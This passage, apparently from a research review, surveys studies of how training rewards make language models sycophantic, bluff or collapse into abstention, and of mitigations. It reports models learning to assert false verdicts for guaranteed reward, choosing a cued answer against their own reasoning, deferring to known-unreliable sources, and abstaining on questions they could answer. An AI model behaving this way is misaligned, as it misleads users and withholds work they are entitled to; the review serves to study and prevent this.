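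Bottman and Oblomkov note that other rewards have the same structure, including the one Zouak and colleagues used, which gave credit to well-formed counterexamples that failed the check. A reward that gives credit for a suggested answer also has this structure.

| Judging programs | Answering with a suggestion |
|---|---|
| Calling a buggy program correct earns b | Repeating a wrong suggestion earns c |
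| A confirmed counterexample earns r | A correct answer of the model's own earns 1 |
| Correct programs, where the unchecked verdict is right | Questions where the suggestion is right |

The carry-over between the two kinds of program also has a parallel. Questions where the suggestion is right make the model more likely to defer, which is why the deference threshold, s + c(1 − s), is above c. If the model later learns to tell good suggestions from bad ones, this effect fades. When the suggestion is bad, the model's own answer then earns more reward on average than deferring whenever its chance of being right exceeds c.

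These experiments differ from deference to a user mainly in that their prompts contain no cue to what the user believes. The bluff is always the word CORRECT, so a model can collapse into bluffing just by becoming more likely to say it. A model that defers has to work out the user's belief from each prompt and repeat it. The experiments show that a guaranteed reward can make a model assert something false, but not that it teaches a model to look for the answer someone wants.

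p also isn't really a measure of confidence. Before reinforcement learning, the two-level model gave the right verdict on 99% of underivable puzzles, but only 77% of its supporting lists were valid. It sometimes judged a puzzle correctly but failed to prove it. Unlike the model in the planet question, which defers because it is unsure which answer is right, these models were rarely in doubt about the questions they learned to bluff on. They learned to bluff because an honest verdict without valid evidence earned nothing.

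The experiments are also small. Random seeds clearly matter near the threshold, but every code run and most ends of the brackets used only one. It is unknown whether the same ratios would hold for much larger models or longer training.

### When the sure payment is for a safe fallback

Developers often want a model to choose a safe fallback in some cases, such as abstaining or undoing its changes. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error. They found that a model can learn to rely on the fallback so heavily that it stops attempting the task.

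In one experiment, a small network navigating a maze could either reach the goal or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. Its initial success rate was about 0.2. When the reward for retreating, c, was 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, it kept some ability to reach the goal but soon stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 up, it always retreated. These runs used RLOO, which compares each sample with the average of the others. Training with GRPO also collapsed at a c of 0.4.

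The same thing happened to language models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with a c of 0.4 ended up abstaining on every training problem. Another, trained to play Minesweeper with a c of 0.5, never completed a board and never hit a mine.

Arora and colleagues attribute the collapse to vanishing gradients, which also make a settled habit of deferring slow to undo. Vanishing gradients explain why the collapse lasts, but comparing c with the success rate better explains why it starts. In the maze, the boundary was close to the initial success rate, as that comparison predicts.

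Their remedy, GracefulRL, changes the quantity that training maximises to

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(probability of no error).

The logarithm of a small probability changes steeply, so rare successes have a large effect on training. On a set of AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter model prompted to be cautious made errors on 8.9% of attempts, compared with 79.1% for standard training, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. In Minesweeper, setting c to 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. The team suspects that learning to play safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

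The new objective also changes when the model should try. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the model should always try when q is at least c, and otherwise try a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With a c of 0.5 and a q of 0.2, it should try 62.5% of the time, whereas maximising average reward would mean never trying. GracefulRL thus avoids collapse partly by allowing attempts that lose reward on average. In practice, a group of samples with no successes still pushes the model only towards the fallback. When the team set c to 0.8 in the maze, runs with 16 or 32 samples per group collapsed, while runs with 64 kept some successes.

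A more obvious safeguard is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why it can fail. If a is the probability of answering, the penalty's pull back towards the starting model is proportional to a(1 − a) times the change in the log-odds of answering. This pull becomes very weak when the model has almost stopped answering. For a model that started out answering 88% of questions, it is 0.50 when the model answers half of them and 0.009 when it answers one in a thousand. Bottman and Oblomkov's runs also included a small KL penalty, and many still collapsed.

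In Che and colleagues' analysis, collapse requires three conditions: answering every question loses reward on average, questions share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer, and the model can choose to abstain during training. Under these conditions, hard questions teach the model to abstain on easy ones.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 within ten steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. All three seeds gave the same result.

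The average reward can rise throughout such a collapse, because abstaining earns zero and answering everything earned less. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and kept abstaining for about 6,000 steps, then began answering again before step 8,000. The team ran it only once, but the run shows that even a long collapse can end.

Che and colleagues recommend that models answer every question during training and also report their confidence, leaving the decision to abstain until deployment. Their reward combines the Brier score with a larger reward for correctness. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions, with an accuracy of 94%. However, the researchers read its confidence from its internal activity with a linear probe; the model did not state it in words.

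## Do trained models follow suggestions more when they are unsure?

Developers rarely publish the rewards used to train released chatbots. Outsiders can still check whether a chatbot keeps its own answer when it is confident and takes the user's when it is unsure, which is the behaviour a deference threshold would produce.

### Pushback on firm and hesitant answers

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, looked for this pattern with a two-step test called MUSE. They first asked a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times and measured how much its answers varied, using entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, where p is an option's share of the answers. Entropy is 0 if all the answers agree, 1 bit if they split evenly between two options and 2 bits if evenly among four. In the second step, the model chose among four options, one of them correct. The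 researchers then proposed a fifth option, always a wrong one, and asked the model to decide between its first choice and the new option.

They tested six open-weight models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they used 50 repeats and 300 questions per subject. Each cell in the table gives two switch rates in per cent, the first for questions on which all the repeated answers agreed and the second for questions on which at least one differed.

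| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 37.1 → 50.5 | 32.2 → 43.1 | 13.5 → 40.9 | 22.8 → 33.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 → 53.2 | 26.2 → 32.0 | 11.8 → 29.1 | 14.1 → 17.4 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 25.2 → 25.4 | 23.2 → 32.5 | 7.4 → 21.4 | 7.4 → 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 48.9 → 67.2 | 45.0 → 56.4 | 20.0 → 60.6 | 40.4 → 61.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4 → 14.8 | 10.9 → 11.0 | 5.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 4.6 |
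| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 → 48.2 | 24.3 → 54.5 | 7.0 → 77.2 | 10.0 → 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6 → 18.1 | 9.8 → 16.3 | 5.5 → 21.9 | 13.9 → 29.9 |

In 27 of the 28 pairs, the models switched more often when their answers had varied. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which switched eleven times as often on economics. But uncertainty made almost no difference to Granite on diagnosis or to Olmo on treatment and business, and little difference to GPT-5.4 on diagnosis.

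The most dramatic figure is based on few questions. Llama's overall switch rate on economics was 9.9%, which implies that only about 4% of the questions, or about 35 of 844, were in the uncertain group. About two thirds of its switches were still on questions where all 100 answers had agreed.

A threshold does not easily explain those switches. A model that is certain of its answer gets less reward by deferring whenever the credit is below 1, yet every model switched away from some unanimous answers, at rates from about 5% to 49%. Guo and colleagues call this pure sycophancy and attribute it to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. That is plausible, but they did not test the models before that training.

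Unanimity is also a loose measure of certainty. A model that gives a different answer 1% of the time will still produce 100 matching answers 37% of the time. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, since the frequency of an answer is not the probability that it is correct. Asking a model to re-evaluate a question may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

Entropy also doesn't translate directly into q, the confidence in the deference threshold. A model that splits its probability evenly between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. A model that gives one option 81% and divides the rest evenly among three others also has an entropy of about 1 bit, but it has far more reason to keep its first choice.

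Two further experiments varied the suggestion. In the threshold s + c(1 − s), a more believable suggestion has a higher s, so a model should accept it more readily. Guo and colleagues ranked the wrong options by how often each model chose them, then suggested either the most or the least popular. Models switched to the most popular option more often, whether or not their first answers had varied.

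The researchers also varied the source of the suggestion, from a neutral request to consider another option, to a user's own opinion, to the view of an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched answers more often along that sequence, but the pattern differed between models. On economics questions, citing an authority made Mistral and Qwen more likely to abandon unanimous answers, while it affected GPT-5.4 only when the model was already uncertain.

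### A careful reader would also switch when unsure

Even without partial credit, when c is 0 and the threshold is s, an honest model defers more often when its own answer is weak. The new option in MUSE was always wrong, but the models had no way to detect this. Similarly, a doctor torn between two diagnoses has good reason to reconsider when a senior colleague proposes a third, and more reason than a doctor who is sure of the diagnosis.

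Guo and colleagues draw a similar comparison with social psychology, which distinguishes people who conform to avoid conflict from people who conform because they think others know more. They liken switching when the model is certain to the first kind of conformity, and the extra switching when it is unsure to the second. The division is useful, but it doesn't separate rewarded agreement from reasonable trust, because partial credit raises the threshold and so also produces extra switching when the model is unsure.

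A model can also be open to suggestions without being good at judging them. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave two small models hints on questions that the models got wrong without them. The models followed more than half of the correct hints and more than half of the wrong ones.

### A constant push can resemble a threshold

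A model might show the MUSE pattern without weighing its confidence. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* measures how hints change the answers of three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, the researchers selected 800 questions and picked one option per question, right or wrong, to hint at. They chose these options so that the model's probability of giving them without a hint ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 1. The hint was an added sentence saying that a professor, a friend or "my dog" thought this option was the answer. The researchers sampled each question 200 to 500 times with the hint and 200 to 500 times without it.

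They expressed the results in log-odds. If an answer has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2 and 10% has about −2.2.

On average, a hint added roughly the same amount to the suggested answer's log-odds for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%. A hint presented as a dog's opinion added 2.4 in Qwen and 2.1 in Gemma, while a professor's opinion added 3.9 and 3.4. A friend's opinion had almost exactly the same effect as a dog's. The probabilities of the other options all fell by roughly the same proportion.

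Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The effect on the probability depends heavily on where it starts.

| Probability of the suggested answer | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a shift of 2 | 7% | 28% | 45% | 76% | 88% | 99% |

The same shift towards a suggested answer can make a hesitant model mostly defer while a confident one mostly keeps its answer. Suppose that, without the user's remark, a model answers the planet question with C 70% of the time and B 20% of the time. Adding 2 to the log-odds of B raises B to 65% and lowers C to 31%. If the model instead starts with C at 90% and B at 5%, the same shift leaves C ahead, by 68% to 28%. With a shift of this size, the suggested answer becomes more likely than not once its starting probability exceeds about 12%, so a constant shift looks like a soft threshold.

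The two explanations predict different results when the model gives a suggested answer almost no probability. A shift of 2 raises an answer's probability from 0.1% to less than 1%, however low the model's confidence in its own answer. Under half credit, a model that always chose the answer with the highest expected reward would repeat the suggestion whenever its confidence in its own answer was below about 50%. The hint measurements can't show which explanation is right because they are least reliable for such improbable answers. Most sets of 500 samples would not contain an answer with a probability of 0.1% even once.

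The constant is also only an average, and suggestions swayed the models much more on some questions than on others. When the dog's suggestion swayed a model on a question, the friend's usually did too. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.86 in Qwen, 0.89 in Gemma and 0.78 in SmolLM3.

### How a reward could produce the constant

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* offers a possible origin for the shift, namely a reward for following hints combined with a KL penalty. Suppose training pays R whenever the model gives the hinted answer and nothing otherwise, and β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let x₀ be the probability that the starting model gives the hinted answer and x the probability after training. The reward treats all the other answers alike, so the cheapest way to reach any given x is to leave their proportions unchanged. Training then maximises

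Rx − β[x log(x/x₀) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − x₀))].

The first term is the average reward and the second is the penalty. At the maximum, a small change in x makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

R = β[log(x/(1 − x)) − log(x₀/(1 − x₀))].

The bracket is the change in log-odds, so that change must equal R/β regardless of the starting probability. With a reward of 1 and a β of 0.5, the log-odds of every hinted answer rise by 2, as in the table above.

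The same method works for partial credit. Take a set of questions with the same q and s that look alike to the model. At the optimum, each answer's probability is multiplied by e raised to its average reward divided by β. The logarithm of the ratio between the suggested answer and the model's own answer therefore changes by

[s + c(1 − s) − q]/β.

The bracketed term is the deference threshold minus the model's confidence. With a strong penalty, the model defers somewhat more often when its confidence is below the threshold and somewhat less often when it is above. As β approaches 0, this gradual change becomes a sharp switch at the threshold.

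Credit for wrong suggestions contributes c(1 − s)/β to that change. If c is 0.5 and β is 0.2, a suggestion with a 10% chance of being right gains 2.25, and one with a 90% chance gains 0.25. In lines that the researchers fitted to the data, the average measured shift changed by only about 0.4 between those two points. That looks more like a flat bonus for agreement, whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Human raters might give such a bonus when they prefer responses that share their views. The comparison is rough, though, because it assumes that the probability of giving an answer matches its chance of being right.

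The derivation also describes a different quantity from the one the hint study measured. R/β is the difference between a trained model and its starting model on the same hinted prompt. The hint study compared one finished model's answers with and without a hint. That difference equals the starting model's response to the hint, plus the change that training made on the hinted prompt, minus the change that training made on the unhinted prompt. The last change may not be zero, even if training never used the unhinted prompt, because the same network processes both prompts.

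The researchers therefore trained a very small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, in a setting where they could measure all three parts. It learned 800 artificial four-choice questions and two sources of hints, a weak one that carried no information and a strong one that was right about 47.5% of the time. The team then gave a reward of 1 for the hinted answer, whichever source gave the hint, and set β to 0.6, so the derivation predicts a gain of 1.67 on hinted prompts.

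The network then followed even the weak source, and its average response was nearly flat over the middle range. It still responded more to the strong source, because the new push added to what it had learned about the sources. Its answers without hints had also drifted. In one of the two versions of the experiment, this drift largely explained why its answers to some questions were easier to sway than others, whichever source gave the hint.

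So a reward for following hints can produce a curve like those of the language models. But the researchers chose the point at which to analyse the network because its curves resembled the ones they wanted to explain, and they ran each version only once. They also say they have not shown that such a reward shaped Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM3.

### When the source is known to be unreliable

A model that treats suggestions purely as evidence should ignore a worthless source and move away from the suggestions of a source that is usually wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* tests this by telling Qwen and Gemma in each prompt how accurate a predictor is and that, when wrong, it picks at random among the three incorrect options.

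Bayes' rule gives the correct response to a suggestion. On a four-option question, a predictor with accuracy r names the right answer with probability r and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − r)/3. The model should therefore multiply its odds for the named option by 3r/(1 − r), which is 1 when r is 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift in log-odds | Gemma | Qwen |
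|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Gemma's response hardly depended on the stated accuracy. Qwen's was about right at 95% and much too high at every other stated accuracy. In the top row, the prediction implies that the option it names is wrong, yet Gemma chose that option 73% of the time, up from 49%, and Qwen chose it 79% of the time, also up from 49%.

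Both models could use an explicit negative hint. When the prompt said a professor thought the answer was *not* a certain option, the log-odds of that option fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A hint attributed to a "malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the suggested option by about 0.4 in both. In another test, the hint was inside text that appeared to be from a web page, and a warning not to rely on it reduced the hint's influence without removing it.

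Deferring to a source known to be worthless is the sign of partial credit described earlier, and on that test Qwen and Gemma behave as if they had been rewarded for agreeing. But the test works only if the model has understood that the suggestion is worthless. It is quite possible that models with about two billion parameters react to the letter in the prompt and make poor use of the sentence around it, which would produce the same behavior.

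Larger models make better use of statements about a source's accuracy. For example, the four tested by Shapira and colleagues deferred more to sources with a better stated record. But the stated accuracies were 20%, 50% and 90%, and the questions had up to ten options, so even a source that was right 20% of the time could be better than a guess. The 20% setting therefore does not show what these models would do with a source they knew to be useless.

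The same team tested whether models give extra weight to a user's opinion. When a user and another source, such as a professor, each supported a different wrong answer, models that gave up their own answer more often sided with the source that seemed more trustworthy. But a user's bare opinion moved the models more than the same opinion from an unnamed friend or stranger. *BASIL* treats this kind of difference as the sign of sycophancy. It measures how far a third party's opinion shifts a model's stated probability, then counts only the additional shift when the user holds that opinion.

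In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the models that the user would never see the answer and that only a grader checking the facts would. The user's wrong suggestion influenced the models about as much as before. This counts against the idea that models knowingly flatter someone they expect to read the reply. It counts less against the idea that past rewards produced the behaviour, because training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent whether or not the model represents who gives the reward. A habit formed that way could easily persist when the user won't see the answer.

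Deference and ordinary learning from the prompt also seem to rely on some of the same weights. In each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, chosen using only examples in which the model had given in to a mistaken or doubtful user. The models then gave in less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed close to normal. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using examples with reliable sources and no user opinion, about a third matched the original set, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. Researchers who inspect a trained network may therefore have trouble telling rewarded agreement from a general willingness to learn from the prompt.

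### Training in which the cue pays

Experiments in which researchers set the reward avoid this guesswork. The three below give either no credit or full credit for following a wrong cue, so they don't test partial credit.

Confidence should not matter in models that follow nearly every cue, like those from the training by Turpin and colleagues described earlier. In that training, a correct answer to a question with a cue would have earned no reward, however confident the model was in it.

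At the other extreme, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, rewarded only correct answers. They trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on multiplication and division problems, each with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time, so s was 0.75 and c was 0. An honest model should copy the guess whenever its own answer has less than a 75% chance of being right.

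The model copied wrong guesses increasingly often during training, and its accuracy levelled off near 75%, which is what copying every guess would achieve. Copying is the right policy for a model that is bad at arithmetic, even when wrong answers earn no reward. But it can also keep the model from improving, because better arithmetic earns no extra reward until the model's own answers are right more than 75% of the time. An average near 75% does not show whether the model still worked out the problems it found easy.

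The outcome depended on more than the reward. Jia and colleagues trained another copy with the same reward, but only the written reasoning contributed directly to the weight updates. That copy solved substantially more of the problems that came with a wrong guess. In a separate experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints. It still followed some wrong hints when tested, so at least part of the habit did not come from that reward.

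Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used a cue that was never wrong in training. They turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and always put the correct answer at A. They rewarded only correct answers, but with s equal to 1, choosing A earned at least as much reward as solving the problem, however good the model was at mathematics. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions.

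Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on about 99% of these questions and got about 26% right. A copy trained on shuffled answer positions chose A on 33% and got 67% right. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. But larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely defaulted to A.

One reason may be that a strong model has less to gain from the cue. A model that already solves 95% of the training problems gets all eight answers in a group right about two thirds of the time, and it learns nothing from such a group. For a model that solves 67%, this happens in only 4% of groups. If so, models learn the shortcut mainly from problems they are unsure about. But Llama 3.1 8B was also good at these problems, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models are vulnerable. The training schedule may also have mattered, because it began with a stage in which models gave only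 a letter, without working, and even a capable model would be less sure of its answer there.

The trained models no longer needed to be unsure to follow the habit, whatever role uncertainty played in forming it. Many worked out the right number but still chose A. A language model acting as judge found that Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option on 66% of the test problems even though its reasoning supported the correct answer. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found this on 19%.

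The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after training with the cue, compared with 27% after training without it. After another 200 steps of training on mathematics problems with shuffled positions, some of the affected models returned to normal on mathematics, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

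## Unplanned credit for agreement, and attempts to remove it

A reward model can give credit for agreement even if no designer chose a value for c. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found a bonus for agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of factual prompts. They also worked out how the bonus arises from human comparisons and when training turns it into behaviour.

### From comparisons to a bonus

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of one response beating another equal the difference between their rewards. If raters choose a response that repeats the user's mistake over a correction 60% of the time, the agreeing response's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction can create this gap.

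Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing responses get higher rewards on average exactly when their average log-odds of winning raters' pairwise comparisons are positive. They assume unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model.

An agreeing response can win most of its comparisons with corrections and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose it wins 60% of comparisons with ordinary corrections, which make up nine in ten, but only 1% with the excellent corrections that make up the rest. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. A few excellent corrections can therefore cancel a mild general preference for agreement.

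Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the bonus for agreement should be largest when the person who asked the question also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and have not tested it.

### When training amplifies it

Recall that under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by w = e^(r/β), where r is its reward, before rescaling. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the user's mistake and 0 for one that corrects it. After training, the rate of agreement is the average of Aw divided by the average of w, with both averages taken over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the starting rate gives

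change in agreement = Cov(A, w) / average of w.

The covariance is positive when agreeing responses have higher weights, on average, than corrections. Because A takes only two values, the covariance equals a(1 − a)(W₁ − W₀), where a is the starting rate of agreement and W₁ and W₀ are the average weights of agreeing responses and corrections. If the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake, a(1 − a) is close to zero and a moderate bonus has little effect.

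Training can make agreement more common even when the reward model favours corrections on average. When the KL penalty is strong, w is close to 1 + r/β, so only the average rewards matter. When it is weak, the responses with the highest rewards have most of the influence, because w grows exponentially with r. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses get 0.5 and the tenth gets 3, for an average of 0.75. With β at 10, training makes agreement slightly rarer. With β at 1, the average weight is 3.49 for agreeing responses (W₁) and 2.72 for corrections (W₀), so a model that agreed 20% of the time ends up agreeing 24% of the time.

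To test the predicted direction of change, Shapira and colleagues sampled N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average reward, and rarer on the others. These results support the theory, but the team measured rewards on responses that a model wrote under instructions to agree or to correct. The theorem concerns responses written without such instructions, and agreeing responses may have the higher average reward on a different share of prompts there.

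### How large the bonus is

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on reasoning and knowledge questions. For each model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt.

| Reward model | Chose a wrong suggestion | Chose a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
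| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

An unbiased reward model would score 0% and 100%. Whenever a wrong suggestion outscores the correct answer, c is above 1, and even a model certain of the correct answer would get more reward by deferring to the suggestion. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, seems to score erratically as well as favor agreement, since even a correct suggestion cut its accuracy on these questions from 100% to 60%.

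The human comparisons show a weaker bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade responses in three public datasets on a scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The model also judged whether the user's claim was valid. The last two rows of the table give the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

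| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred response was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, because the user is often right. But a reward model trained on many valid claims can learn to score agreement highly even when the claim is invalid. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is harder to justify. It fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions, as Chatbot Arena users do, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test that conjecture.

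Designers can also introduce the bonus by accident when a language model does the grading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One rubric included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on 20 such rubrics, one at a time, and on 20 opposite rubrics that played down the same values. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts under the first kind of rubric and 36.9% under the second. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing at step 1,000. However, the team had searched for values likely to cause this, and 20 randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Placing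 a short user profile before the question had a larger effect than the rubrics, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models without any training.

None of this shows that preference training causes most sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three models with public checkpoints, using three benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate sample conversations, every score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

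In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a later training stage that used verifiable rewards, which do not include a human preference for agreement. These models learned from preferences by methods that do not train a separate reward model, so the results do not directly test the reward models above, but they suggest that a bonus for agreement often acts on an existing tendency.

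### Deducting the bonus

The correction that Shapira and colleagues derive is a deduction for agreeing on prompts where the user is wrong. Deducting λ from the reward multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by e^(−λ/β). Agreement returns to its starting rate when W₁e^(−λ/β) equals W₀, so the smallest sufficient deduction is

λ = β log(W₁/W₀)

if W₁ is larger than W₀, and zero otherwise. In the example with β at 1, a deduction of 0.25 is enough. Of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that the original reward would have produced. It changes the balance between agreeing and correcting, but leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone.

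The deduction keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate but doesn't reduce the agreement that was already there, which may be most of the total, based on the evidence from Yang and colleagues. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement and a set of prompts where the developer knows the user is wrong. For a question like the one about the planet, such a developer usually knows the right answer too and could reward it directly. The deduction is more useful for open-ended responses, where a developer wants to keep the rest of what the reward model has learned. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with the deduction they calculate, though they cite earlier work in which a simpler penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy.

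A deduction larger than the bonus makes c negative. The deference threshold, s + c(1 − s), then falls below s, and the model can score higher by keeping its own answer even when the suggestion is more likely to be right. Suppose the suggestion has a 50% chance of being right and the model's own answer has a 40% chance, so an honest model would defer. If repeating a wrong suggestion scores −0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the model keeps its own answer, which lowers its accuracy on such questions from 50% to 40%.

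Deducting λ for all agreement, right or wrong, does more damage. The suggested answer then earns s − λ on average, so in this example a deduction of 0.5 moves the threshold to zero and the model never defers.

A plain binary reward can have the same effect if the user is wrong in every training example. Deferring is then never rewarded, so the model learns to treat s as zero and may reject good suggestions from later users. Whether an attempt to reduce sycophancy goes too far therefore depends on the training examples as well as the reward.

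### Splitting the reward into parts

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) built a training set in which the user is right about half the time. Each of its 800 groups has one question and two bodies of evidence that support opposite answers. The user always asserts the first answer, with one of three levels of claimed authority, so the model can tell whether to agree only from the evidence.

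The team first recorded the model's answer to each body of evidence without any pressure from a user. During training, a separate language model estimated whether each new response implied or contradicted those reference answers. The reward adds up five terms:

- **Pressure resistance** pays for not contradicting the reference answer for the same evidence.
- **Context fidelity** pays for a response that implies that reference answer.
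- **Position consistency** applies when the evidence opposes the user. It pays for taking the side the evidence supports and charges for contradicting it.
- **The agreement penalty** charges for hedging and for implying the user's opinion.
- **Factual correctness** applies only to mathematics and physics questions.

The team trained five models with a supervised warm-up followed by GRPO, then tested them on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. The training set contained no prompts of this form. The rate of sycophantic answers fell by about 16 percentage points in every model, but Llama 3.1 8B still followed 55% of the suggestions, down from 71.5%.

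Removing terms one at a time showed that most of them have separate effects. Without the agreement penalty, a score for hedging and echoing the user rose from 0 to 0.29, while the other scores hardly changed. Without the pressure resistance term, the difference between responses under low and high pressure grew from 0.03 to 0.15.

The five reward terms are only partly separate. GRPO receives only their weighted sum, so the weights still determine the result when the terms conflict. Factual correctness also uses the same formula as context fidelity, so on mathematics and physics questions the two amount to a single term with a larger weight.

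The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so it lowers the reward for some correct answers. The reward still favours the correct side as long as the other terms outweigh the penalty. They seem to have done so in Llama 3.1 8B, where a score for how much responses to the two bodies of evidence differed rose from 0.30 to 0.42. If every user in the training set had been mistaken, nothing would have counteracted the same penalty.

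The training was also fragile. In an early attempt without the warm-up or a strong KL penalty, the model had drifted into hedged responses of under 60 tokens by step 400. These responses earned similar rewards, so GRPO had almost no reward differences to learn from.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, adapt their reward from the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. The reward doesn't need an answer key, human comparisons or a detector of agreement.

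The model answers a true-or-false question 64 times, with the user's opinion in the prompt. Each response also includes a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The main part of the reward is the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's actual share of the 64 responses divided by the share predicted for it across those responses. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 70% of the responses are "false", but each response came with a prediction that only 60% would be. "False" then scores log(0.7/0.6) = 0.15, and "true" scores log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29. The method rewards answers that are more common than predicted, not simply the majority answer. If everybody gives the same answer and predicts it with certainty, everybody scores zero.

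Rewarding answers that prove more common than the group predicted can favour honesty. People who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than other people think it is, so they expect the group to underestimate it. Giving their own opinion is therefore their best chance of earning the reward, and they lose that advantage if they repeat the user's opinion instead.

To apply this to a language model, Mytsyk and colleagues make three assumptions:

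1. Each response behaves like a survey respondent who draws an opinion from the model's underlying belief and tries to maximise its score.
2. Holding one opinion rather than another changes what a respondent should expect the others to say.
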